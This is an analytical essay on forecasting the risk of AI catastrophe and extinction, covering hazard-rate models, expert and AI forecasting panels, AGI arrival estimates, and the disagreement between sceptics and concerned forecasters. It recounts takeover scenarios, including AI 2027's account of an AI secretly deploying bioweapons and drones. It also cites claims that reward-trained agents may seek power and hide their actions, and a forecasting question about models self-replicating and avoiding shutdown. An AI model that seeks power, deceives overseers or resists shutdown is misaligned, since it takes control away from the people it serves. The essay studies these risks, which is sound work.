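If most of the danger comes from a transition, anything that brings the transition closer should move the risk into earlier years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel allows a rough check because it gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The panel's medians imply these hazard rates, counting from June 2026 to the end of each deadline year. The third row uses the overall figures in the institute's AIRO announcement, which are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

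| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | To the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Expert panel, overall | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AIRO's four models | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

The yearly risk peaks between 2031 and 2050 if progress is slow, and before 2031 if it is rapid. An earlier transition would produce this shift, but it can't be the whole explanation. If rapid progress only made the transition happen earlier, there should be less risk left for the second half of the century than with slow progress, but the experts put the yearly risk in that period about five times as high. In their written reasons, they argued that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which would make the transition itself more dangerous. Some may also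 expect dangers that persist after it.

AIRO includes a similar comparison. Its models forecast how the best AI system would score on the Epoch index in March 2027, then forecast the risks again assuming the score reached the 75th percentile of that forecast. The probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This is limited evidence because it comes from conditional forecasts about AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters rival the best humans on ordinary questions, but that experts still think they are worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones. He adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

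#### AI as a continuing danger

AI could also be a state risk. If many people have access to systems that can design a virus, each year brings another chance that one of them will use a system to do so. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models this kind of persistent risk in a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risks, and in which economic growth makes extinction more likely. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises by the same amount each year. In another, the hazard rate rises towards a ceiling and stays near it.

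The hazard does not come down again in either version while the economy grows. Any yearly risk that stays above some fixed level, however low, eventually adds up to near-certain extinction. Humanity can have a lasting chance of survival only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough. For instance, a yearly rate of 1% that halved every ten years would add up to a total risk of about 13% over all future time.

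Under the "time of perils" idea, the annual risk rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, summarise the idea as the claim that technology has raised the danger and that civilisation is in a unique period in which it will "secure stability or perish". A forecaster who accepts this claim has a reason to expect the annual risk to peak. One who thinks that dangerous technologies will keep arriving should expect the annual risk after 2050 to be at least as high as before.

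#### Learning from quiet years

The hazard rate in a forecast can fall even if the world becomes no safer. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be fragile, with a 2% risk of catastrophe every year, or robust, with no risk. The forecast for next year is 1%. Extending that 1% over a century with the formula for a constant risk gives 63%, but the right answer is 43%. Even over unlimited time, the risk can't exceed 50%, the chance that the world is fragile. Each year without a catastrophe makes it slightly more likely that the world is robust, so after 50 such years the forecast for the next year would be about 0.5%.

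*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticizes people who extended experts' yearly probability of about 1% for nuclear war over a century. A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk should learn from a run of peaceful years, unlike someone flipping a coin they know is fair, who learns nothing from a run of heads. In the paper's more realistic example, the chance of nuclear war within 100 years is 76% if the yearly rate is fixed and 57% if the forecaster revises it along the way. A reader pointed out that extrapolating Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century would be an even clearer mistake, because most of that chance comes from AI, which is a transition risk.

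Learning could explain part of the fall in AIRO's hazard after 2050, because reaching 2050 without an AI catastrophe would be evidence that AI was never as dangerous as people feared.

### Checking a set of forecasts for coherence

Forecasts are coherent if one person could hold all of them without contradiction. The strictest check across deadlines is that the probability of extinction by a later date can't be lower than the probability by an earlier one. This check also applies to a group's median, which can't fall if every member gives an equal or higher probability for the later date. If the median does fall, either at least one person contradicted themselves or different people answered the two questions.

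The same logic applies across events and scenarios. An AI catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, and an overall forecast should lie between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The expert panel's forecasts pass both tests. A stricter test is to calculate how much weight on rapid progress would produce the overall figures if slow and rapid were the only possibilities. That weight is 24% for 2030, 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. A single forecaster should get the same weight for all three dates, because the scenarios always concern progress by 2030. But the panel's figures are medians, and progress could fall between the two scenarios, so a discrepancy of this size isn't alarming.

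A forecaster could pass these tests with probabilities of 1% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 30% by 2100, but would still need to explain why the danger almost disappears for 20 years and then returns. So it's worth computing the hazard rates and asking what would have to happen to produce them.

AIRO's forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause are 0.04% within 12 months, 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. These imply annual hazard rates of 0.04%, 0.32%, 0.39% and 0.24% over the successive periods. Subtracting the rates for AI leaves roughly the risk the models forecast from other causes, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. That risk is 0.03% for the first year, 0.18% a year from then until the end of 2030, and about 0.10% a year for the rest of the century.

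It is hard to see why dangers other than AI should become six times as great in late 2027 and then shrink by almost half after 2030. AI might make wars and engineered pandemics more likely without being their proximate cause, but that would explain the rise better than the fall. Slow disasters could also explain some of the rise, since an outbreak that began in the summer of 2027 might not have killed a tenth of humanity by September. Subtracting one median from another may also have distorted the figures. Or the models may give a very small number whenever a question says "within 12 months", without working out what their 2030 forecast implies for each year. If so, part of the fourteenfold jump in the AI hazard after the first year may come from how the models answer questions and not from any change in the danger.

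Because AIRO runs every week, readers can also check whether its forecasts change as they should. The 2030 deadline is fixed, so each year without a catastrophe removes some of the risk from that forecast. With a constant hazard, one such year would cut the forecast from 0.47% to about 0.36%. But AIRO's own figures put hardly any of the risk in the first year, so without other news its 2030 forecast should still be about 0.46% in September 2027.

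The 12-month forecast, by contrast, has a deadline that moves forward with the calendar. It is now 0.01%, and the implied hazard from September 2027 to the end of 2030 is 0.14% a year. The 12-month forecasts issued in that period should therefore rise to about 0.14% on average. They need not rise in every possible future, since the models' forecasts might reflect a small chance of very dangerous progress and otherwise little change. But if in September 2028 the 12-month forecast is still 0.01% and the forecast through the end of 2030 is still around 0.45%, nearly all of that risk would have to fall in the last 16 months before the deadline, at a rate more than 30 times that of the year before.

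## Estimating the risk within months or a few years

Forecasters already know a lot about the next few years. Most of the companies, power stations and armies of 2028 exist today, and people or AI systems would have to build any machine that kills people that year in the time that remains. Forecasters can use this knowledge to list the steps that would have to happen before the deadline, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. They can then compare the result with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past.

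### A chain of preconditions

The example here is the probability that AI causes extinction by the end of 2030, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, as in the 2022 tournament. Even Hubinger, who put the risk above 10% within a decade, described the risk from present models as low, so the chain starts with a more capable system. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, not forecasts.

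| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, a developer builds AI far better than humans at almost everything | 30% | 30% |
| People permanently lose control of it | 20% | 6% |
| It sets out to kill everyone before 2031 | 10% | 0.6% |
| It gets the weapons and machines it needs, and nobody stops it | 10% | 0.06% |
| Its attack leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by the end of 2030 | 10% | 0.006% |

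The result is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. Spread over four years, that is roughly 15 in a million per year. Ord's estimate for all natural risks together comes to one in a million per year, so if these five numbers are right, the annual risk from AI until 2031 is about 15 times the natural risk.

The fourth step is especially uncertain because nobody has data on it. Two forecasters who agree about every other step could still reach answers that differ by a factor of 100. One who thinks that armies and intelligence services would almost certainly notice the preparations might give the fourth step 1%, which lowers the answer to one in 170,000. Another who thinks that such an AI would nearly always succeed might give it close to 100%, which raises the answer to about one in 1,700.

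A chain of probabilities can also mislead when every number looks reasonable. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and an AI that has armed itself despite opposition from every government would probably have more than a 10% chance of managing the last step. Raising that step from 10% to 50% makes the final result five times as high. Splitting a step tends to push the result down. Someone who divides the fourth step into five parts and gives each a cautious 50% gets about 3% for the step instead of 10%, without any new evidence. Estimating the whole step directly as well helps show whether the answers agree.

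The table also covers only extinction caused by losing control of an AI. A person could use AI to design a virus without anyone losing control of it, so a full estimate adds the probabilities of the different routes.

### The bottleneck argument for very low numbers

People who think extinction by 2030 is extremely unlikely often attack the last three steps. Much of their criticism concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In one of its two endings, AI agents automate AI research by 2027, create smarter and smarter versions of themselves, and kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *AI 2027* describes the killing in only a few sentences, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*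 The AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that such scenarios focus on the wrong step, with long explanations of how a superintelligence could come to have bad goals but only two or three vague paragraphs on the extinction itself. Kaveh accepts that machines could become better than the best humans, but objects that the scenarios' designers take their intuitions from computers, where a clever attacker can copy a program in seconds. Building a machine civilisation would require moving enormous amounts of material around the world, and a simultaneous attack on every country would have to be prepared without anyone detecting it. Kaveh thinks the physical world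 has too much friction for an analogy with chess, where the stronger player can be expected to win somehow.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He writes that he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. He also denies that today's machines are superintelligent or trying to take over.

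The tournament's threshold for extinction makes the last step difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.9% of the more than eight billion people alive would leave over eight million survivors, about 1,600 times the threshold. Some of the 2022 superforecasters pointed out the difficulty of killing people in very remote places. An attacker would have to find these people separately and would have little time to do it before a deadline four years away.

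These bottlenecks affect some routes more than others. The need for steel and solar panels is a much bigger obstacle to a rapid robot build-out than to a virus, which copies itself. Secrecy might not be necessary either. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, who suggests that governments and militaries may come to depend fully on AI systems. In that case, people would build much of the machinery and hand it over. Steckler thinks seizing military power would still be far harder than such accounts assume, and is more worried about poorly controlled AI in military settings, which could do great harm without a takeover.

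So the argument gives more support for a low probability of extinction by 2030 than for a low probability of an AI disaster by then. It also provides little evidence about whether the dangerous system will exist.

### How much AI can change before the deadline

Software can improve a lot in a short time. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly software tasks, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It calls this length a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the length of task models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If this pace holds, the length will grow tenfold in a year, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

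A forecaster who judges the first step of the chain by today's models is therefore likely to underestimate it. In January 2026, for example, Cotra predicted that the best model would handle tasks of about 24 hours by December. By early March a new model had an estimated length of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but METR measured it on new and harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether her view in January or in March was more accurate.

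The trend seems more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although one kind of systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, time horizons would grow by that much in a little over four months.

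A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If AI were improving at METR's pace on OpenAI's real work, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. That delay would affect a forecast for the next year far more than one for the century. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

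Even very fast progress would not make every step in the chain more likely. In *Updates from METR report*, which responds to an earlier report, Tom Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back that acceleration. The steps that Kaveh and Marcus doubt depend even less on software, since a model that can do seven weeks of programming still needs someone or something to manufacture and transport its weapons.

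### Paul Christiano's forecasts of losing control

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years in a footnote.

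His reasons follow the first two steps of the chain. OpenAI has predicted that AI might fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take several months to several years. Once that happens, each improvement makes the automated researchers better at finding the next one. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide their actions. He considers recent incidents evidence that this is more than theoretical.

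Christiano's two estimates imply that the yearly risk of losing control rises. It is 4% in the first year and, if control isn't lost then, 11.5% over the next two years, or about 5.9% a year. This rise fits his uncertainty about when the automation will come.

Ten weeks later he sounded more worried. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without serious precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply that, without a slowdown, superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the same year in well over 30% of cases.

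It isn't clear how far his estimate moved. His earlier 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% if you compare ratios, so he could have used the same words in September. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

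Christiano said in September that his numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. He knows the technology well, and his argument is a good reason not to treat the first two steps as negligible, but it is a much weaker reason to choose 10% over, say, 3%.

### Loss of control and deaths can fall in different windows

The day after Christiano's September statement, AIRO's AI models put the risk of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. His 4% is 400 times as high, but he was forecasting a permanent loss of control of AI, which could happen in 2027 with everyone still alive. AIRO's question requires a tenth of humanity to die before the deadline. Christiano wrote that most people "could die" as a result of losing control, but he didn't say when.

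One reason to expect a delay is that an AI that still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a motive to keep them alive until machines could replace them. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills humanity roughly three years after AI research is automated, partly because it has to build its industry first.

Christiano, for example, gives a 15% chance of takeover in the three years to September 2029. If we assume, purely for illustration, that half of such takeovers end in extinction after five years, the eventual risk of extinction from them is 7.5%. The risk by the end of 2030 is zero, because even a takeover the day after he published his statement would not kill everyone until September 2031. Anyone who saw only the 2030 figure would badly underestimate the forecaster's concern.

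News reports often blur these events. Chivers (2026) quoted Christiano on losing control under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, mentions a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. This is also a forecast about control, and such a takeover would not require factories. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's estimate of "maybe 20%" within a year, which covers death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war.

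People deciding when to act should usually pay more attention to the loss of control than to the later deaths. If the loss is irreversible, anything that could prevent those deaths has to be done before control is lost.

### Whether anyone can justify one in a million

The most sceptical participants in the 2022 tournament put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.0001%, the same figure the median superforecaster gave for extinction. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody can assign a probability this low without a really good reference class, a set of similar cases that shows how often such things happen.

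No such set exists for AI. Forecasters would need around a million eight-year periods to observe a frequency of one in a million, but our species has existed for only about 300,000 years, or fewer than 40,000 such periods. The tournament's figure for natural extinction, around 0.004% by 2100, works out at about 0.0004% for the years to 2030. The superforecasters therefore thought AI was about a quarter as likely as nature to cause extinction by 2030, though they had much less evidence about AI.

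Kwa's rule is too strict if it excludes every other kind of evidence. We can be almost certain without a reference class that humanity won't move to Mars within a year, because there aren't enough rockets. The same kind of reasoning could justify a probability of one in a million for AI extinction within the next week. It is less convincing over longer periods, because there is more time for things the forecaster hasn't thought of.

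A forecaster without a reference class has to rely on a chain of reasoning and allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose you estimate the risk at one in a million, but you think there is a 1% chance that you have overlooked something important and the true risk is one in a thousand. That possibility alone adds 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000, so your overall probability should be about 11 times your original estimate.

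The 2022 forecast is now somewhat less well supported, because the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Raising their 1% chance of AGI by 2030 to 25%, without changing anything else, increases the estimate from one in a million to one in 40,000. Kwa's objection therefore looks right for an eight-year forecast about a fast-changing technology, but the corrected estimate is still very small.

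### A good short-window question: epidemics in 2028

Forecasters have more evidence to use when the event is smaller and the question includes something they can measure before the deadline. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

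The question specifies the event, the threshold and the year, 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* states that the test results were to come from the first quarter of 2026, so anyone could check the condition about two years before 2028. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and at 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

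The 0.3% baseline passes a rough check against history. Samotsvety counts four pandemics that killed over a million people, which implies a rate of 4% a year. Epidemics that kill at least 100,000 must be at least as common, so the baseline implies that people cause fewer than one in 13 of them.

Most participants expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030, but when the researchers checked, OpenAI's o3 model had already passed it, by April 2025. The forecast does not seem to have risen to 1.5% as a result. In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in 2028, which also counted $1 trillion in damages. Their median was again 0.3%. The surveys used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but people may attach less importance to a test score once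 AI has achieved it than when they only imagine it.

The survey accompanied a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. After seeing these results, forecasters lowered their median to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The trial used models from mid-2025, a serious limitation for a forecast about 2028 even if progress is slower than METR's measurements suggest.

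The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so only part of the 0.3% concerns deliberate attacks, with or without AI.

An extinction forecast that uses this figure would also need the probability that an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or about one person in 80,000, goes on to kill nearly everyone. None of Samotsvety's four pandemics came close to killing everyone, but none of them was caused by a weapon.

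## Estimating the risk over decades

Forecasters know far less about 2100 than about 2030. The companies, armies and power stations of the 2090s mostly don't exist yet, and neither does any AI that could threaten humanity then. Long-range forecasters therefore have to account for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and how well society will respond.

### Adding up the arrival years

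One way to combine these uncertainties is to take each possible arrival year separately. Estimate the chance that AGI arrives in that year, and then the chance that it causes extinction between its arrival and the deadline. Multiply the two numbers, do the same for every other year before the deadline, and add up the results:

P(extinction by D) = Σ a(y) × d(y, D), for every year y up to the deadline D

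Here a(y) is the chance that AGI arrives in year y, and d(y, D) is the chance that AGI arriving in that year causes extinction by D. The results for each year can be added because AGI can first arrive in only one year. Society's response can affect both probabilities. A treaty that slows development makes an early arrival less likely, and better safeguards lower the danger whenever AGI arrives. The formula leaves out extinction caused by AI that falls short of AGI, which a full estimate would include.

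The arrival dates in the example below come mostly from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose forecasts for slow and rapid progress appeared in earlier sections. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

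The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, the experts put the chance of its arriving by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. The panel's superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so they reach even odds in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

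The table uses these figures and an assumed 5% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Purely for illustration, it also uses a 5% chance that AGI causes extinction, whenever it arrives, with that risk spread evenly over the first ten years after arrival.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Extinction risk added by end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
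| 2031 to 2039 | 15% | – | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | – | 0.55% | 1% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% | – | – | 1% |
| 2066 to 2100 | 20% | – | – | 0.86% |
| Total | 80% | 0.05% | 1.55% | 3.86% |

AGI that arrives between 2027 and 2030 will have existed for two years, on average, by the end of 2030. Two tenths of its extinction risk falls within those two years, which is a 1% chance of extinction. Multiplying that by the 5% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2030 gives the 0.05% in the first row.

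The total for 2100 is 77 times the total for 2030, although AGI is equally dangerous in every row. A factor of 16 comes from AGI being more likely to arrive by 2100 (80%) than by 2030 (5%). The rest comes from the delay between arrival and extinction, because even if AGI arrives before 2031, four fifths of the danger from it falls after 2030.

An early AGI might be more dangerous because nobody would be ready for it. Suppose the danger is 10% if AGI arrives before 2040 and 2.5% if it arrives later. The total risk becomes 0.1% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2100. AGI that arrives before 2040 now accounts for more than half of the century's risk, but 97% of the century's risk still lies after 2030.

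Expecting AGI sooner also raises the estimated risk by 2030 proportionally far more than the risk by 2100. If the danger is again held constant at 5%, but the chance of AGI rises to 30% by the end of 2030 and 95% by 2090, the risk by 2030 grows sixfold, to 0.3%, while the risk by 2100 grows by less than a quarter, to 4.75%. People who disagree about whether AGI is four or 24 years away can therefore give similar estimates for 2100, provided they agree about how dangerous it is.

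### How far to trust the arrival dates

Experts have quickly changed their forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that a large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

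The definition matters even more than the year of the survey. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to use the machines as well as developers to build them. That is 69 years later than the date for machines merely able to do every task. A forecaster who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it runs most of the economy should use something like the later date, which puts more than half of the arrival probability after this century. Sarma and colleagues add that framing a question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

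Some evidence also suggests that LEAP's members underestimate how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, for the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR found for its 50% measure, it would go from three hours to eight in about five months.

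AI is unusually strong at software, though, and LEAP's definition of AGI covers every primarily non-physical occupation. The miss is a reason to move some probability to earlier years, but we can't tell from it how much to move.

### How the danger is spread after arrival

LEAP's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered AI catastrophe. The experts' median forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI progresses before 2030.

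| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The ratio between the scenarios is largest at the shortest horizon, which the arrival model may explain. In the slow scenario, AI is still an assistant to human workers in 2030, so more dangerous systems have almost no time to arrive and do harm before the deadline. By 2100, they have had another 70 years to do so. The remaining factor of five is consistent with the experts' view that rapid progress also makes the transition more dangerous. The absolute gap between the scenarios, however, grows from 0.9 to 8 percentage points.

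The ratio of 12.5, however, depends heavily on one very small estimate. If the median for slow progress by 2030 had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio would have been five at every horizon, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

The rapid scenario also says something about d, the danger after arrival, because in it very capable AI exists by 2030. Yet only one of the ten percentage points of risk falls before the end of that year, and five fall after 2050, more than two decades after such AI appears. The median expert evidently doesn't expect humanity to be safe once it has survived the first few years. (AIRO's AI models are more worried still, with 12.3% by 2100 even without assuming rapid progress.)

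Users of the forecasting website Metaculus seem to disagree. In *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, will_aldred (2024) asked them for almost exactly the probability the arrival model needs, though for extinction from any cause. By October 2025, 142 forecasters had put that probability at 2%. On another Metaculus question, 76 forecasters also gave a 2% chance that AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100. If AGI is very likely this century, those two forecasts imply little risk in the decades after the first five years. On a third question, which assumes that AI wipes out humanity before 2300, users gave February 2046 as the median date of the last death.

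The forecasts come from different groups, and Metaculus rounded both answers to a whole percent. The LEAP experts were also forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity, which wars and epidemics long after AGI arrives could more easily cause. Still, whether the danger is brief or lasting greatly affects what a first decade without catastrophe would mean. Surviving until 2040 after AGI in 2030 would be very good news if nearly all the danger comes within five years of AGI, but if LEAP's experts are right, most of the risk would still be ahead.

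### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Long-range forecasts differ so much that the Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate project to find out why. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides of a dispute work together to identify what divides them. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

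The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The organisers recruited the 11 concerned participants mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and looked for people likely to put the chance above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

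Each participant forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups still didn't overlap at the end, since the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. Even this small convergence was partly unrelated to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

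Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since each side could state the other's best arguments well. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to leave beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether a collaboration had shifted beliefs on either side, only about 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

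#### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Of these, participants forecast 33 in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. For each forecast question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think existential catastrophe was.

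The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while a "no" would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%.

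For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of around 5%. Most of that reduction comes from cases in which nothing alarming happens and the concerned person becomes slightly less worried.

Part of the reason is that someone who gives a very low probability has to expect most evidence to leave it very low. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of later moving to 1%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2% to the present forecast, twice the sceptic's stated figure. Another reason is that almost anything could happen in the 70 years that would remain after 2030.

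The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treated these changes of mind as signs of new evidence, which they expected to find convincing only if it had convinced someone who reasons as they do.

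### Whether the dispute is about speed

The gap looks much smaller over a thousand years. Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of severe harms from AI, including extinction, the world's population halving, and average life satisfaction falling below four out of ten.

| Period in which a severe harm from AI happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
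| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40% instead of 30% because the medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the total. The concerned group puts almost all of the risk in this century, while the sceptics put most of it later. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for "the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". He thought AGI would take longer to build than people think, then take time to become misaligned and a long time to try to kill everyone.

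The two groups disagree little about when AI will become very capable. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. If the catastrophe requires AI of this kind, dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of arrival gives a danger by 2100 of roughly 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about d in the arrival model.

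Part of that disagreement is about how quickly capable AI will gain power. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that companies or governments would choose not to deploy what they had built. They put the chance of world economic growth above 15% in any year by 2070 at 2%, against 43% for the concerned group.

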